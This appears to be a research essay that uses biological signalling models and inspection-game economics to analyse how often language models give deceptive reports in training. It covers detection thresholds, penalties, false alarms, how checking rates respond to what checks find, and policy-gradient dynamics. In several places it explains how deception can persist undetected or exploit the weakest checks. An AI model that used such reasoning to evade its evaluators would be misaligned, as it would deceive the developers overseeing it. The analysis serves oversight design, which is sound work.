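Females gain nothing from the display at this equilibrium. A female who responds to it averages exactly 1, the same as if she declined every male. If she could see quality directly, she would average 1.25. The display does carry information, since a displaying male has a 50% chance of being high quality, compared with 25% for males overall, but this only makes accepting him as good as declining. Females continue to respond because none of them could do better by stopping. Receivers' continued trust in a signal is therefore weak evidence that the signal benefits them.

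If the penalty for a low-quality male's false display rose from 0.5 to 0.9, just as many males would deceive, but females would accept 90% of displaying males instead of half. Deception disappears only when the penalty reaches 1, the most he could gain.

An equilibrium can be hard for a population to reach. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated how often populations reach complete honesty, and how often they reach a hybrid equilibrium, in which signals are only partly honest. According to the handicap principle, signals stay honest because they are too costly to fake. In the simulated game, a child that may or may not be needy can send a costly signal, and a parent decides whether to give up some resource. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs that allowed complete honesty and 1,000 that allowed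 a hybrid equilibrium, and tried 1,000 starting populations for each set. In almost half of the games that allowed complete honesty, hardly any populations reached it. Populations reached hybrid equilibria much more often, even when the child had both a high-cost and a low-cost signal. The payoffs were random numbers, not measurements from animals, so the results tell us more about the theory than about how common partial honesty is in nature.

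The modelled populations also did not necessarily settle into equilibrium. When most signals are honest, receivers believe them more, so more senders deceive. Receivers then stop believing the signals, deception stops benefiting senders, and the cycle starts again. In Kane and Zollman's equations, the average over a full cycle equals the equilibrium mixture, but a measurement at one moment could be far from it.

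### Receivers who pay to check

The females in the courtship game can only believe or disbelieve a signal. Most real receivers can also examine the signaller more closely, but doing so has drawbacks, which Dawkins and Guilford argue earlier theories of honest signalling neglected. A red deer stag can judge a rival's strength from how fast he roars, but the rival roars at his full rate only if the stag does too, and both may end up exhausted. A female who judges males by how long they display has to stay and watch, sometimes where predators can find her.

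When extra information isn't worth the effort or risk of getting it, receivers do better with conventional signals that are easy to assess, such as a patch of plumage associated with high status. These signals are not guaranteed to be true. Receivers rely on what they have learned from earlier encounters and only occasionally test whether an individual is as strong as it looks, which Dawkins and Guilford call probing.

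Suppose a female in the courtship game can check a displaying male's quality before deciding, which reduces her payoff by 0.1. A check saves her a loss of 1 if the display is false, so it is worthwhile only if more than 10% of displays are false. Below that level she does best to accept every displaying male without checking, which encourages more low-quality males to display. The false share therefore settles at 10% instead of 50%. She benefits from the signal again, since a displaying male is now worth 1.8 to her on average instead of 1.

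Deception falls further as the loss from checking shrinks, but some remains as long as that loss is above zero. Dawkins and Guilford expect cheats to be infrequent, and the calculation supports this only if the loss from checking is small compared with the loss it prevents. If checking caused a loss of 0.4, the share of false signals would settle at 40%, and above 0.5 females would never check.

How often receivers check depends on how much a failed bluff harms the bluffer. If a low-quality male loses only the effort of his display, females must check half of the displays to remove the advantage of bluffing. Dawkins and Guilford argue that conventional signals are stable if probing harms a cheat much more than an honest signaller, and in that case receivers can check much less often. Game theorists study this trade-off between checks and penalties as the inspection game.

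Probing can also be dangerous, because a rival with a high-status badge may really be a strong fighter. Honest signallers thus protect bluffers, as wasps protect the hoverflies that resemble them. Checks in training carry no such danger. They are limited by time and computing power, and developers can choose how much of each to use.

Dawkins and Guilford cite one field observation that fits their account. Sievert Rohwer found in 1975 that birds were more likely to respect badges of status when food was scattered than when it was in clumps worth fighting over. This suggests that animals test a signal more readily when more is at stake, although birds might simply be more willing to fight over a rich clump.

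### Bluffing in threat displays

Courtship displays take effort, but many threats take none. In a game that Enquist published in 1985, two animals compete for something valuable, and neither knows whether the other is strong or weak. Each makes one of two effortless displays, one signalling strength and the other weakness, and then attacks, flees, or waits to see whether the other withdraws. An honest weak animal signals weakness and retreats if its opponent signals strength. A bluffer is a weak animal that signals strength.

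Suppose that half the animals are strong and that the prize is worth 20. When two weak animals fight, each wins half the time and loses 4 whether or not it wins. A strong animal attacks any opponent that makes the strong display, and a weak bluffer loses 12 because it cannot escape in time. A weak animal's average payoff is then as follows.

| Weak animal's display | Against a strong animal | Against an honest weak animal | Against a bluffer |
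|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Bluff | −12 | 20 | 6 |

When bluffers are very rare, a bluffer averages 4 and an honest weak animal averages 3, so bluffing spreads. Bluffers then meet one another more often, and their advantage shrinks. Bluffers and honest weak animals do equally well when a quarter of weak animals bluff, at which point one strong display in five is false. Both kinds then average 2.25, less than the 3 that weak animals would average if none bluffed.

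A larger penalty reduces bluffing in this example. If strong animals inflicted a loss of 13 instead of 12, only an eighth of weak animals would bluff, and at 14 none would. In the courtship game, a higher cost changed how often females believed a display but not how many males deceived, because females adjust their behaviour until accepting and declining are equally good. In the threat game, an honest weak animal clearly does better to retreat from a strong display even when one in five is false, so its response stays the same and the number of bluffers changes instead. Whether a penalty makes deception rarer therefore depends partly on whether the receivers adapt to it.

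Biologists have disagreed about whether mixtures of honesty and bluffing would ever evolve. Helgesen and colleagues found none in their simulations and concluded that no working theory of such a mixture existed. In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) responded by allowing all 36 strategies possible in the game and varying the payoffs and starting populations. Populations that started with a random mixture of strategies usually ended up without meaningful signals, while those that started with eight sensible strategies often evolved either honest signalling or a mixture with bluffing. In the narrow range of payoffs that Helgesen and colleagues had used, meaningful signals rarely evolved from any starting point.

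Számadó argues that random starting points are unrealistic because threat displays probably developed from behaviour that was already informative, such as the first movements of an attack. This is plausible, but he took most of his payoffs from regions where an earlier study had found signalling. His results show that bluffing can evolve and persist, but are less informative about how often to expect it. The objection about starting points matters less for language models, because their words already have meanings when training by reward begins.

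Számadó also describes two ways a population can contain the same amount of bluffing. Either a quarter of weak animals always bluff, or every weak animal bluffs a quarter of the time. Opponents who meet animals at random would face the same odds in both cases. A language model's policy could produce a false report every time on 5% of tasks, or on 5% of attempts at every task. The share of deceptive outputs would be the same, but developers could tell the two apart by sampling many outputs per task.

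### When punishment leaves some deception

Paper wasps have facial markings that indicate how aggressive they are, and earlier experiments suggested that other wasps punish individuals whose behaviour does not match their markings. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) describes a simulation inspired by these wasps. It had 3,000 agents in weak, medium and strong castes, and 85% of them began with a false signal. Weak agents could bluff, while strong agents could pretend to be weak to attract opponents they would beat. Winners took a share of the loser's resources, and the share was 25 percentage points larger if the loser had signalled falsely. When an agent ran out of resources, its replacement copied the signalling strategy of the richer of two agents chosen at random from the same caste.

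After two million encounters under these rules, almost no deceptive agents remained. Clark and Kimbrough then halved the settings. Deception still disappeared from the medium caste, but it persisted among the weak agents, and about a third of the strong ones remained deceptive. The deceptive strong agents had three to four times the resources of the honest ones, probably because only losers incurred the penalty and strong agents lost only to one another. If so, even a severe penalty would have little effect on deceivers who rarely incur it.

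Clark and Kimbrough have weak evidence for interpreting the remaining deception as a mixed equilibrium. When they halved the settings, they also halved the agents' starting resources and running costs, so the penalty was not the only thing that changed. The deceptive share among strong agents was also still declining. With all settings at a tenth of their original values, the share did not change, but this reflects an absence of selection rather than a balance, because on average only one strong agent died in each run and there was almost nobody to replace. A training run also stops after a limited number of updates, so any deceptive outputs left at the end may be ones that training has not yet removed.

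Deception can also persist because a signal has several audiences. Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why Animals Lie*, analysed a signaller overheard by listeners with different interests, such as potential mates and competitors. A signal that is false for one audience may still be useful to another, and the signaller can deceive fairly often and still be believed. The New York Times (2006) gives the example of male green frogs. A male calls to attract females but sometimes attacks whoever arrives, which drives off rival males waiting to intercept the females. The females still do better to trust the call than to ignore it. Reeve told the newspaper that the theory still needed detailed experimental tests.

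### When deception is only temporary

When a caterpillar attacks a tomato plant, neighbouring plants connected to it by underground fungi increase their defences. Some biologists believe that the attacked plant is warning its neighbours. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, analysed whether such warnings could evolve. In their model, an attacked plant can spend resources on a signal, and neighbours that respond spend resources on defences but suffer less when the attack reaches them. Honest warnings do not evolve in this model because the neighbours compete with the sender for space. This is true even when the neighbours are relatives, since relatives also compete with one another.

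False warnings between plants can evolve at first, because neighbours that prepare for an attack that never comes waste resources and become weaker competitors. Selection then favours plants that ignore warnings, and the false signals stop working. Scott and colleagues therefore expect dishonest signals between plants to be short-lived.

Whether honest and deceptive signals coexist depends on whether honest senders benefit from being believed. Receiver adaptation doesn't explain the difference between the plant and courtship games, since receivers can adapt in both. In the courtship game, high-quality males do better when females trust the display, so they continue to display even when half of all displays are false. An attacked plant gains nothing when its warning is believed, and its competitors become stronger. Honest warnings therefore disappear, and false warnings fail too because they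 depend on honest ones to be believed.

Two variations of the model by Scott and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, honest warnings could be stable if plants could direct them to relatives. In the second, the fungus sends the warning and benefits because it trades nutrients for carbon, and healthy plants are better trading partners. Honest warnings by the fungus can therefore evolve, while false ones never benefit it because they would weaken its partners.

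In training, honest reports of success persist because finished work earns reward. If a task is too difficult for the language model, however, every report of success is false. An evaluator who learned from experience would come to ignore these reports, but a grader with fixed rules would not, so deception that is temporary among plants could become permanent in training.

### False signals in the wild

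Mantis shrimps, among the best-known bluffers, defend their burrows by raising their large, clawlike limbs, which can strike crushing blows. After moulting, their soft new shell leaves them vulnerable, but they still make the display, and Dawkins and Guilford report that it deters intruders effectively. They note that the frequency of this bluff is limited by the length of the moult, not simply by frequency dependence. If a mantis shrimp were soft for 5% of the time and displayed as often as usual, about 5% of its displays would be false, even if intruders would tolerate many more. A low rate of deception therefore does not prove that receivers are keeping it low.

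Song sparrows provide evidence of lasting individual differences in the use of threat signals. They sometimes sing very quietly before a fight, and Számadó reports that this soft song predicts an attack better than other threatening songs do. It takes almost no effort to produce, so its honesty seems to depend on how opponents retaliate. Some less aggressive birds still overuse threat signals, while some aggressive ones underuse them. Számadó suggests that frequency dependence could maintain both kinds of bird, as in his simulations, but the differences alone do not show this.

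Some animals also deceive with false alarms. Shrikes use them to scare other shrikes away from food. Fork-tailed drongos use them to make meerkats abandon their prey, but also give genuine warnings of predators. Scott and colleagues cite the drongos as an example of deception that can be stable because it is infrequent enough for listeners to still benefit from responding. Számadó also lists fiddler crabs and American goldfinches among species that bluff in contests.

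These accounts describe the frequency of deception with words such as "occasionally" rather than measured rates, so we cannot tell from them whether the animals are near a hybrid equilibrium. Testing this would require knowing the proportion of signals that are false, what the receiver gains by heeding a true signal, and what it loses by heeding a false one. If a meerkat loses one meal by fleeing from a false alarm but would lose its life once in every fifty real alarms it ignored, even a system in which most alarms are false could be stable. A low rate of false alarms would then need another explanation, such as drongos having few chances to steal.

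## What checking rates and penalties imply for the share of deceptive outputs

In the courtship game, bluffing stops paying once females check half of the displays. A similar threshold applies to a language model in training. Suppose that an uncaught deceptive output earns *g* more than an honest output on the same task would have earned, and that a caught one earns *F* less. If the evaluator catches a fraction *q* of deceptive outputs, the average advantage of deception over honesty is

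(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *F*.

The advantage of deception falls to zero at *q* = *g*/(*g* + *F*), and above this threshold honesty has the higher expected reward. The detection probability *q* is the checking rate *c* multiplied by the sensitivity *s*. The table also gives the checking rate needed to reach the threshold if an evaluator recognises 80% of the deceptive outputs it checks.

| Detection probability *q* | Penalty needed per unit of gain | Checking rate at *s* = 0.8 |
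|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 62.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 12.5% |
| 4% | 24 | 5% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.25% |

An evaluator that checks one output in twenty therefore has to penalize a caught deceptive output by 24 times what an uncaught one gains. Only the ratio of penalty to gain matters, so multiplying every score by ten has no effect.

Penalties this large are hard to impose if scores run from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of sixteen repair attempts, a caught false report scored 0, the same as an admission of failure, so *F* was zero. If the grader had rerun the tests for only some reports, false reports would still have earned more than admissions on average.

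Giving partial credit for honest admissions reduces the gain from a false report and adds a penalty for being caught. On a scale from 0 to 1, if an admission scores 0.9, an uncaught false report gains only 0.1 and a caught one loses 0.9, so a detection probability of 10% is enough to cancel the expected gain. But finished work scores the same as an uncaught false report, so it also earns only 0.1 more than an admission, and the language model has little incentive to finish the work. Scores below zero avoid this problem, because the developer can give 1 for finished work, 0 for an admission and −9 for a false report that a check exposes.

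The threshold also has to hold in every situation that the language model can tell apart. If an evaluator checks a quarter of coding tasks and no writing tasks, the average is 12.5%, but the model always gains by deceiving on writing tasks. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a similar problem from early work on arms control in its survey of inspection games. An inspector had a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the other side could count them and safely commit a violation once they were used up.

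### Checks that make mistakes

A check can also flag an honest output by mistake. If the false-alarm rate is *f* and the evaluator punishes every flagged output equally, an honest output loses *c* × *f* × *F* on average. Deception then stops paying when the checking rate reaches

*c* = *g* / (*sg* + *F*(*s* − *f*)).

The table gives this rate for a sensitivity of 0.8.

| False-alarm rate | *F* = *g* | *F* = 9*g* | *F* = 24*g* |
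|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 64.5% | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 16.1% | 6.6% |
| 60% | 100% | 38.5% | 17.9% |

Occasional false alarms hardly change the required checking rate, but frequent ones can push it above 100%, which no evaluator can reach. This happens when *F*/*g* is below (1 − *s*)/(*s* − *f*). For example, with a sensitivity *s* of 50% and a false-alarm rate *f* of 30%, deception is more rewarding than honesty at every checking rate unless the penalty is at least 2.5 times the gain. If checks flag honest outputs as often as deceptive ones, larger penalties don't help, and if they flag honest outputs more often, larger penalties make honesty less attractive.

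False alarms can do harm even when the checking rate is high enough. With a false-alarm rate of 20% and a penalty of 24*g*, an honest report of success loses about 0.32*g* on average. A language model could avoid this loss by understating its success, since a check is unlikely to flag an admission of failure.

Human evaluators may also become less willing to flag outputs when the penalty is large. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which people judged suspected wrongdoers from an imperfect signal of guilt. They were less likely to punish when fines and uncertainty were high, and they worried far more about punishing innocent people than about missing guilty ones. A similar reluctance among raters could cancel the effect of a larger penalty. If raising the penalty from 4*g* to 9*g*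 made raters half as likely to flag a deceptive output, the required checking rate would stay at 25%.

A sender can also choose the form of deception that checks are least likely to recognise. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a game by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the inspector first fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate and then looks for the test least likely to miss a violation. The inspected party responds with the violation that this test is most likely to miss. The value of *s* in the threshold should therefore be the sensitivity to the kind of deception that is hardest to detect among those the language model can produce, which may be much lower than the average sensitivity on a set of known examples.

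An evaluator with limited time can make a few thorough checks or many quick ones. Suppose it has 20 minutes for 100 outputs. If it spends one minute on each of 20 outputs and recognises 10% of the deceptive ones, *q* is 2%. If it spends five minutes on each of four outputs and recognises 80%, *q* is 3.2%, so thorough checks are better. If the quick check recognised 20%, *q* would be 4% and quick checks would be better. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, Avenhaus and Kilgour found the same rule for an inspector who divides effort between two parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each additional minute adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, and divide the time between both if it adds less.

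### Checking at a fixed rate

The simplest evaluator checks the same fraction of outputs throughout training, whatever it finds. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) notes that someone without an umbrella who is deciding whether to stay at home only has to consider the probability of rain, while a driver tempted to speed faces police who may respond to what drivers do. He calls treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. But a grader with a fixed checking rate is like the weather, so comparing the gain from deception with the risk of being caught is the right calculation.

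Whether deception spreads or declines depends on which side of the threshold the detection probability falls. Suppose the penalty is nine times the gain *g*, so that the threshold is 10%. At a detection probability of 9%, deception has an average advantage of 0.1*g*, however common it is. Training then keeps making deception more common, and nothing the evaluator does stops the increase. If deception took over completely, 91% of outputs would be deceptive and uncaught. At 11%, honesty has an average advantage of 0.1*g*, and deception becomes rarer.

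Raising the penalty can therefore reverse the direction of training or leave it unchanged. With a detection probability of 9%, raising the penalty from 9*g* to 11*g* lowers the threshold from 10% to 8.3%, so training discourages deception instead of favoring it. After an increase from 2*g* to 8*g*, training still favors deception, though by a smaller margin.

### Checking only when it pays

Checks take people's time or computing power, and an evaluator may check only when it expects to find enough. Let *k* be the cost of a check and *B* the value to the evaluator of catching a deceptive output. If a fraction *x* of outputs is deceptive, a check brings *x* × *s* × *B* on average, so it pays only when *x* is above *k*/(*sB*). When deception is rarer, the evaluator stops checking, deception becomes profitable, and its share rises. When deception is more common, the evaluator checks more, deception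 becomes unprofitable, and its share falls. Both sides do equally well with either choice when

*x* = *k* / (*sB*) and *c* = *g* / (*s*(*g* + *F*)).

This is the equilibrium of the inspection game, the same kind of hybrid equilibrium as in the courtship game with checks. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015) gives the same solution for inspections that always detect an offence.

The penalty does not appear in the formula for the deceptive share, *x*. If a check costs 1, a catch is worth 50, sensitivity is 0.8 and the gain from undetected deception is 1, the deceptive share is 1/40, or 2.5%. Raising the penalty from 2 to 9 reduces checking from 42% to 12.5% of outputs, because fewer checks are enough to cancel the expected gain. The deceptive share stays at 2.5%, but the share of outputs that are deceptive and undetected rises from 1.67% to 2.25%. The table gives the numbers per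 10,000 outputs.

| Penalty *F* | Outputs checked | Deceptive | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 4,167 | 250 | 83 | 167 |
| 9 | 1,250 | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 24 | 500 | 250 | 10 | 240 |

The share of checked outputs that are deceptive is 2% whether the penalty is 2 or 9, but the number of catches is 70% lower at the higher penalty. A developer who counted only the catches might mistakenly conclude that deception had become rarer.

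The evaluator's costs and benefits determine the share of deceptive outputs. If better tools halved the cost of a check, the share would fall to 1.25%. More sensitive checks also reduce the share, but the evaluator still catches the same fraction of deceptive outputs, *g*/(*g* + *F*), because it makes fewer checks.

The penalty does affect the share of deceptive outputs if the value of a catch depends on it. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector keeps the fine, so larger fines make inspections more worthwhile and violations rarer. If the value of a catch were proportional to *g* + *F*, raising the penalty from 2 to 9 would reduce the deceptive share from 2.5% to 0.75%. Something like this could happen in training if a larger penalty changes the language model's policy more and the developer values a catch for that change.

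The balance also requires checks to be worth their cost and penalties to be large enough to deter deception. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, considers an agency for which an inspection costs more than catching even the most serious violation is worth. The agency never inspects, and the people it regulates ignore the rules however large the fines are. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a penalty below a quarter of the gain leaves deception profitable even when the evaluator checks every output, so every output becomes deceptive. A penalty slightly above a quarter of the gain reduces the share of deceptive outputs to 2.5%, and raising the penalty further does not reduce it any more.

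A team that decides how many outputs to read each week based on what it found the week before would be close to this kind of evaluator. The equilibrium does not require the team or the language model to calculate anything, as long as both adjust to past results.

### Committing to a rate in advance

The evaluator can do better by setting a checking rate slightly above the threshold and keeping to it even when checks find no deception. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 12.5%, so always checking 13% of outputs makes deception unprofitable. Training then reduces the deceptive share towards zero. The responsive evaluator in the table checks almost as many outputs, but 2.5% of all outputs remain deceptive because it would check less if deception became rarer.

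Larger penalties help an evaluator that can commit in this way, because they reduce the number of checks it needs. When the penalty is 9, commitment takes 1,300 checks per 10,000 outputs and prevents the 225 uncaught deceptive outputs that the responsive evaluator would have allowed. This is worthwhile if each of those outputs would do enough harm to justify about six checks. When the penalty is 2, the evaluator needs about 4,200 checks to prevent 167 uncaught outputs, so each would have to do enough harm to justify 25 checks.

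In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a setting much like this one, in which people may misreport their circumstances to receive a benefit. The authority commits to an announced audit rate for each kind of claim, and applicants then respond in the way that is worst for the authority. Under these rules, larger penalties or cheaper audits can only benefit the authority. Das and colleagues also found that, under their assumptions, the authority gains nothing by adjusting audit rates to the mix of claims rather than using the best fixed rates.

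An example from their paper shows why the audit rate should be slightly above the threshold. Half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and a false claim to the larger payment carries a penalty of 4. Compared with honesty, a false claim earns the applicant 1 more if it goes unnoticed and 3 less if an audit exposes it, so the threshold is one in four. At exactly that rate, applicants do equally well by lying or being honest, and in the worst case they all claim the larger payment. The authority's return is then 0.25, while at a slightly higher rate it is nearly 1.9.

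False claims that earn more reward must be caught more often to remove the incentive to make them. With a penalty of 9, a false claim that gains 1 has no expected gain once the detection probability reaches 10%, and one that gains 3 has none at 25%. An evaluator that cannot tell the two apart has to catch 25% of both. If the two kinds are equally common and the evaluator can tell them apart, an average detection rate of 17.5% is enough.

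A fixed checking rate is hard to maintain, because checks that deter deception find almost nothing and start to look wasteful. Dilmé and Garrett point out that governments usually delegate enforcement to agencies with motives of their own, and that offenders may not believe an announced rate. Disbelief is a less serious problem in training, because a program can check a set fraction of outputs at random until the run ends, and the language model's policy depends on the rewards it receives, whatever the developer announces. But a developer who catches few deceptive outputs in one training run may reduce the rate for the next.

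### The dispute over penalties

Gary Becker started the modern economic analysis of crime in 1968. According to Franckx, he suggested that the best enforcement would combine the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of arrest. Becker's analysis treats the chance of arrest as given. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, replied that the police choose how much to enforce the law, so a larger penalty reduces enforcement and leaves crime unchanged. He concluded that governments should change the incentives of the police instead. His claim that larger penalties don't reduce crime, often called a paradox, is the same as the result for an evaluator that checks only when checking is worthwhile.

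Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, accepted that Tsebelis's argument holds in some games but showed that it fails in others. Whether a change in one player's payoffs affects that player's behaviour depends on how the player is linked to others in a similar position. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, called Tsebelis's claim the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and argued that it fails if the authority moves first and commits to a policy. Without commitment, it holds only if people choose between separate options, such as offending or not, and only for small enough changes in the payoffs. If offenders can choose any amount of crime and police any amount of enforcement, larger penalties reduce crime.

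Tsebelis answered in 1993 with a game in which even large changes in penalties had no effect, and attributed the opposite result to the non-linear payoffs that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had used. Franckx then analysed a game without commitment in which people choose between several levels of compliance, and the results partly supported both sides. In this game, penalties determine which levels people choose between, but small changes in penalties that leave those levels the same don't affect how often people choose each one.

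A version with two kinds of deceptive output shows what this could mean in training. Suppose that an exaggeration gains 0.4 and is worth 10 to the evaluator if caught, while a fabrication gains 1 and is worth 50. The penalty for fabrication is 9, and the other quantities are as before. If the penalty for exaggeration is 1, the evaluator has to catch 29% of exaggerations to deter them, which is more than enough to deter fabrication too. Only exaggeration persists, at 12.5% of outputs. If the developer raises the penalty for exaggeration to 9, catching 4% of exaggerations is enough to deter them, but fabrication persists at 2.5% of outputs. The larger penalty has replaced many small deceptions with fewer serious ones, and the total value to the evaluator of catching them is the same in both cases.

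Dilmé and Garrett reach a conclusion even less favourable to penalties than Tsebelis's. In their game, a regulator incurs a loss whenever it starts or stops inspecting, for instance because it has to move staff. A conviction reveals that the regulator is inspecting, and offending then stays low for a while because stopping would bring another loss. Larger penalties reduce offending in the short run, but in the long run they lead to fewer inspections, fewer convictions and fewer of these quiet periods, so average offending rises. Dilmé and Garrett note that this prediction is sensitive to the details of their game.

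Perc, Donnay and Helbing (2013) questioned whether there is a stable balance. In *Understanding Recurrent Crime as System-Immanent Collective Behavior*, they simulated criminals, inspectors and ordinary people who interacted only with their neighbours on a grid. When temptation and inspection costs were low, the three groups replaced one another in endless waves. Criminals spread among ordinary people, inspectors replaced criminals, and ordinary people replaced inspectors because they avoided the cost of inspecting. Perc and his colleagues concluded that general statements such as "increasing the fine reduces criminal activity" tend to be wrong.

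Tsebelis's advice to change the incentives of the police has limits in this setting too. In *A double-edged sword*, Perc and Szolnoki (2015) found that larger rewards for punishing criminals increased the number of punishers only up to a point, after which ordinary people became more common and punishers less common. This would be relevant to training only if several evaluators benefited from one another's checks and each could save effort by leaving the checking to the others.

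### How people behave in inspection games

Field studies of punishment and crime disagree, and they cannot easily separate the effect of a penalty from the response of the police. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) therefore tests the game-theoretic prediction in a laboratory experiment. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) reports two experiments at the University of Leipzig with 196 participants in total. The participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds as either possible thieves or inspectors. In each round, two possible thieves could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to see whether that person had stolen.

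A successful theft gained 5 points. A caught thief ended up worse off than an honest participant, by 1 point under the small penalty and 20 points under the large one. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it revealed a theft. The theory predicts that half of the participants steal under both penalties, and that the inspection rate falls from 83% under the small penalty to 20% under the large one. One experiment began with the small penalty and the other with the large one. Rauhut and Junker report the range that covers the middle half of the per-round average rates.

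| Experiment and penalty | Thefts | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| First, small penalty | 54–66% | 48–56% |
| First, large penalty | 33–46% | 31–40% |
| Second, small penalty | 64–72% | 54–64% |
| Second, large penalty | 44–52% | 42–56% |

The large penalty reduced inspections, as Tsebelis predicted, but by much less than his theory requires. It also reduced theft, which contradicts the theory. The pattern was similar in both experiments, so the order of the penalties is unlikely to explain it.

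Undetected theft fell much less than theft itself. If we take the midpoints of these ranges and assume that inspectors could not guess who would steal, about 29% of decisions in the first experiment were undetected thefts under the small penalty and about 26% under the large one. In the second experiment, the figures were about 28% and 24%. Thefts fell by about a third, but inspectors also checked less often, which offset most of the reduction in undetected theft.

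The participants responded to incentives but did not follow them fully. In the first experiment, stealing under the small penalty gained participants nearly 2 points on average at the observed inspection rate, yet about 40% did not steal. Under the large penalty, stealing lost them nearly 4 points on average, yet about 40% still stole. Inspectors also checked too rarely when theft was common and too often when it was rare.

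Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this behaviour with simulated players who judged the risk from their own experience. Players who always made the better choice, given that experience, produced the theoretical averages even though they did not know their opponents' payoffs. When about half of each decision was random, the simulated rates resembled the human ones. In this simulation, larger penalties reduced theft because inspectors did not cut their checks as far as they should have. The close fit is only moderate evidence for this explanation because the researchers chose the amount and type of randomness.

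For an evaluator in training, the simulation is more informative about the paradox than the human data are, because it shows that two sides can reach the inspection equilibrium on average by learning from results. Larger penalties would be more effective than the equilibrium predicts, as they were with the human inspectors, if a developer reduced checks only slowly or kept them above the worthwhile level out of habit.

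### Cycles and chance

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, analysed how crime and inspection change over time when people copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, both rates keep rising and falling in a closed cycle. As in Kane and Zollman's equations, the average over a cycle equals the inspection equilibrium, so the penalty does not affect the average crime rate, though it does affect the size of the swings. With a tenth as many inspectors as citizens, very large penalties led to peaks at which almost all citizens were criminals.

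In a small population, chance can end the cycle. If crime becomes very rare, the last few criminals may happen to switch, and then no criminals are left to copy. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Half of the citizens started as criminals, and half of the inspectors started as active. Crime usually disappeared when the penalty was very large, because the cycle then passed close to zero crime. It also disappeared when the penalty was so small that a caught criminal lost hardly anything. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties between these extremes.

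Neither route transfers easily to training. Large penalties work partly because of how the simulation converts payoffs into behaviour. The chance of copying someone depends on how much better they did, divided by the largest difference possible in the game. A larger penalty for criminals increases that largest difference, so inspectors change more slowly even though their own payoffs are the same. Ishikawa and Fontanari identify this slowness as part of the explanation. Small penalties did not suppress crime, even when they were large relative to a very small gain.

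Small penalties succeed only if detection is perfect. In those simulations, nearly all inspectors became active and the few inactive ones disappeared by chance, so criminals could not escape detection. With imperfect checks, deception would still be advantageous at penalties this small.

Their result for very few inspectors is more relevant to a small team that checks many outputs. A small group of inspectors changes its behaviour much faster than the citizens do, so the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is initially too rare for inspections to be worthwhile, all the inspectors soon stop and crime spreads to everyone. If it is common enough, they all inspect and crime disappears. The size of the penalty makes no difference in this limit. Once crime has spread to everyone in the simulation, it stays that way because inspectors can only copy one another and none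 is still inspecting. A developer can start checking again at any time, but would need some reason to do so without new evidence from checks.

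## How training changes the frequency of a rare deceptive output

The threshold *g*/(*g* + *F*) determines whether training favours deception. How quickly the deceptive share changes and where it stops depend on how the training program turns scores into probabilities. The average advantage of a deceptive output over an honest one is *A* = (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*, which is positive when *q* is below the threshold and negative when *q* is above it.

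### Natural selection and policy gradients

Biologists often describe natural selection with the replicator equation, in which each type grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. If a fraction *x* of a population is deceptive, the average payoff is *xA* above the honest payoff. Deceivers are therefore (1 − *x*)*A* above the average, and their share changes at the rate

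d*x*/d*t* = *A* × *x* × (1 − *x*).

Policy gradient, the simplest kind of reward training, follows a different equation. Suppose a language model answers a prompt with either an honest or a deceptive output, and one adjustable number, the logit, sets the probability *x* of the deceptive one. The logit is the logarithm of the odds *x*/(1 − *x*).

1. A deceptive output appears in a fraction *x* of samples and raises the logit by (1 − *x*) times its score. An honest output appears in the other samples and lowers the logit by *x* times its score. The average change is *x*(1 − *x*)*A*.
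2. A small change in the logit changes the probability by *x*(1 − *x*) times as much, so the probability barely moves when *x* is close to 0 or 1.

Multiplying the two gives

d*x*/d*t* = *A* × *x*² × (1 − *x*)².

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) derives a version for any number of outputs and points out that it contains an extra factor of the output's own probability, which can make an unlikely output very slow to become more likely. The table compares the two equations for an advantage of 1 or −1. The unit of time depends on the size of the training steps, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

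| Advantage *A* | Change in deceptive share | Time under natural selection | Time under policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% to 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| −1 | 1% to 0.5% | 0.7 | 101 |
| −1 | 0.1% to 0.05% | 0.7 | 1,001 |
| +1 | 0.1% to 1% | 2.3 | 905 |
| +1 | 1% to 50% | 4.6 | 108 |

Natural selection takes the same time to halve the frequency of a rare type however rare it is, but policy gradient takes ten times as long to halve a frequency of 0.1% as to halve one of 1%. A penalty on deception can therefore make common deception rare fairly quickly and then take a very long time to remove the rest.

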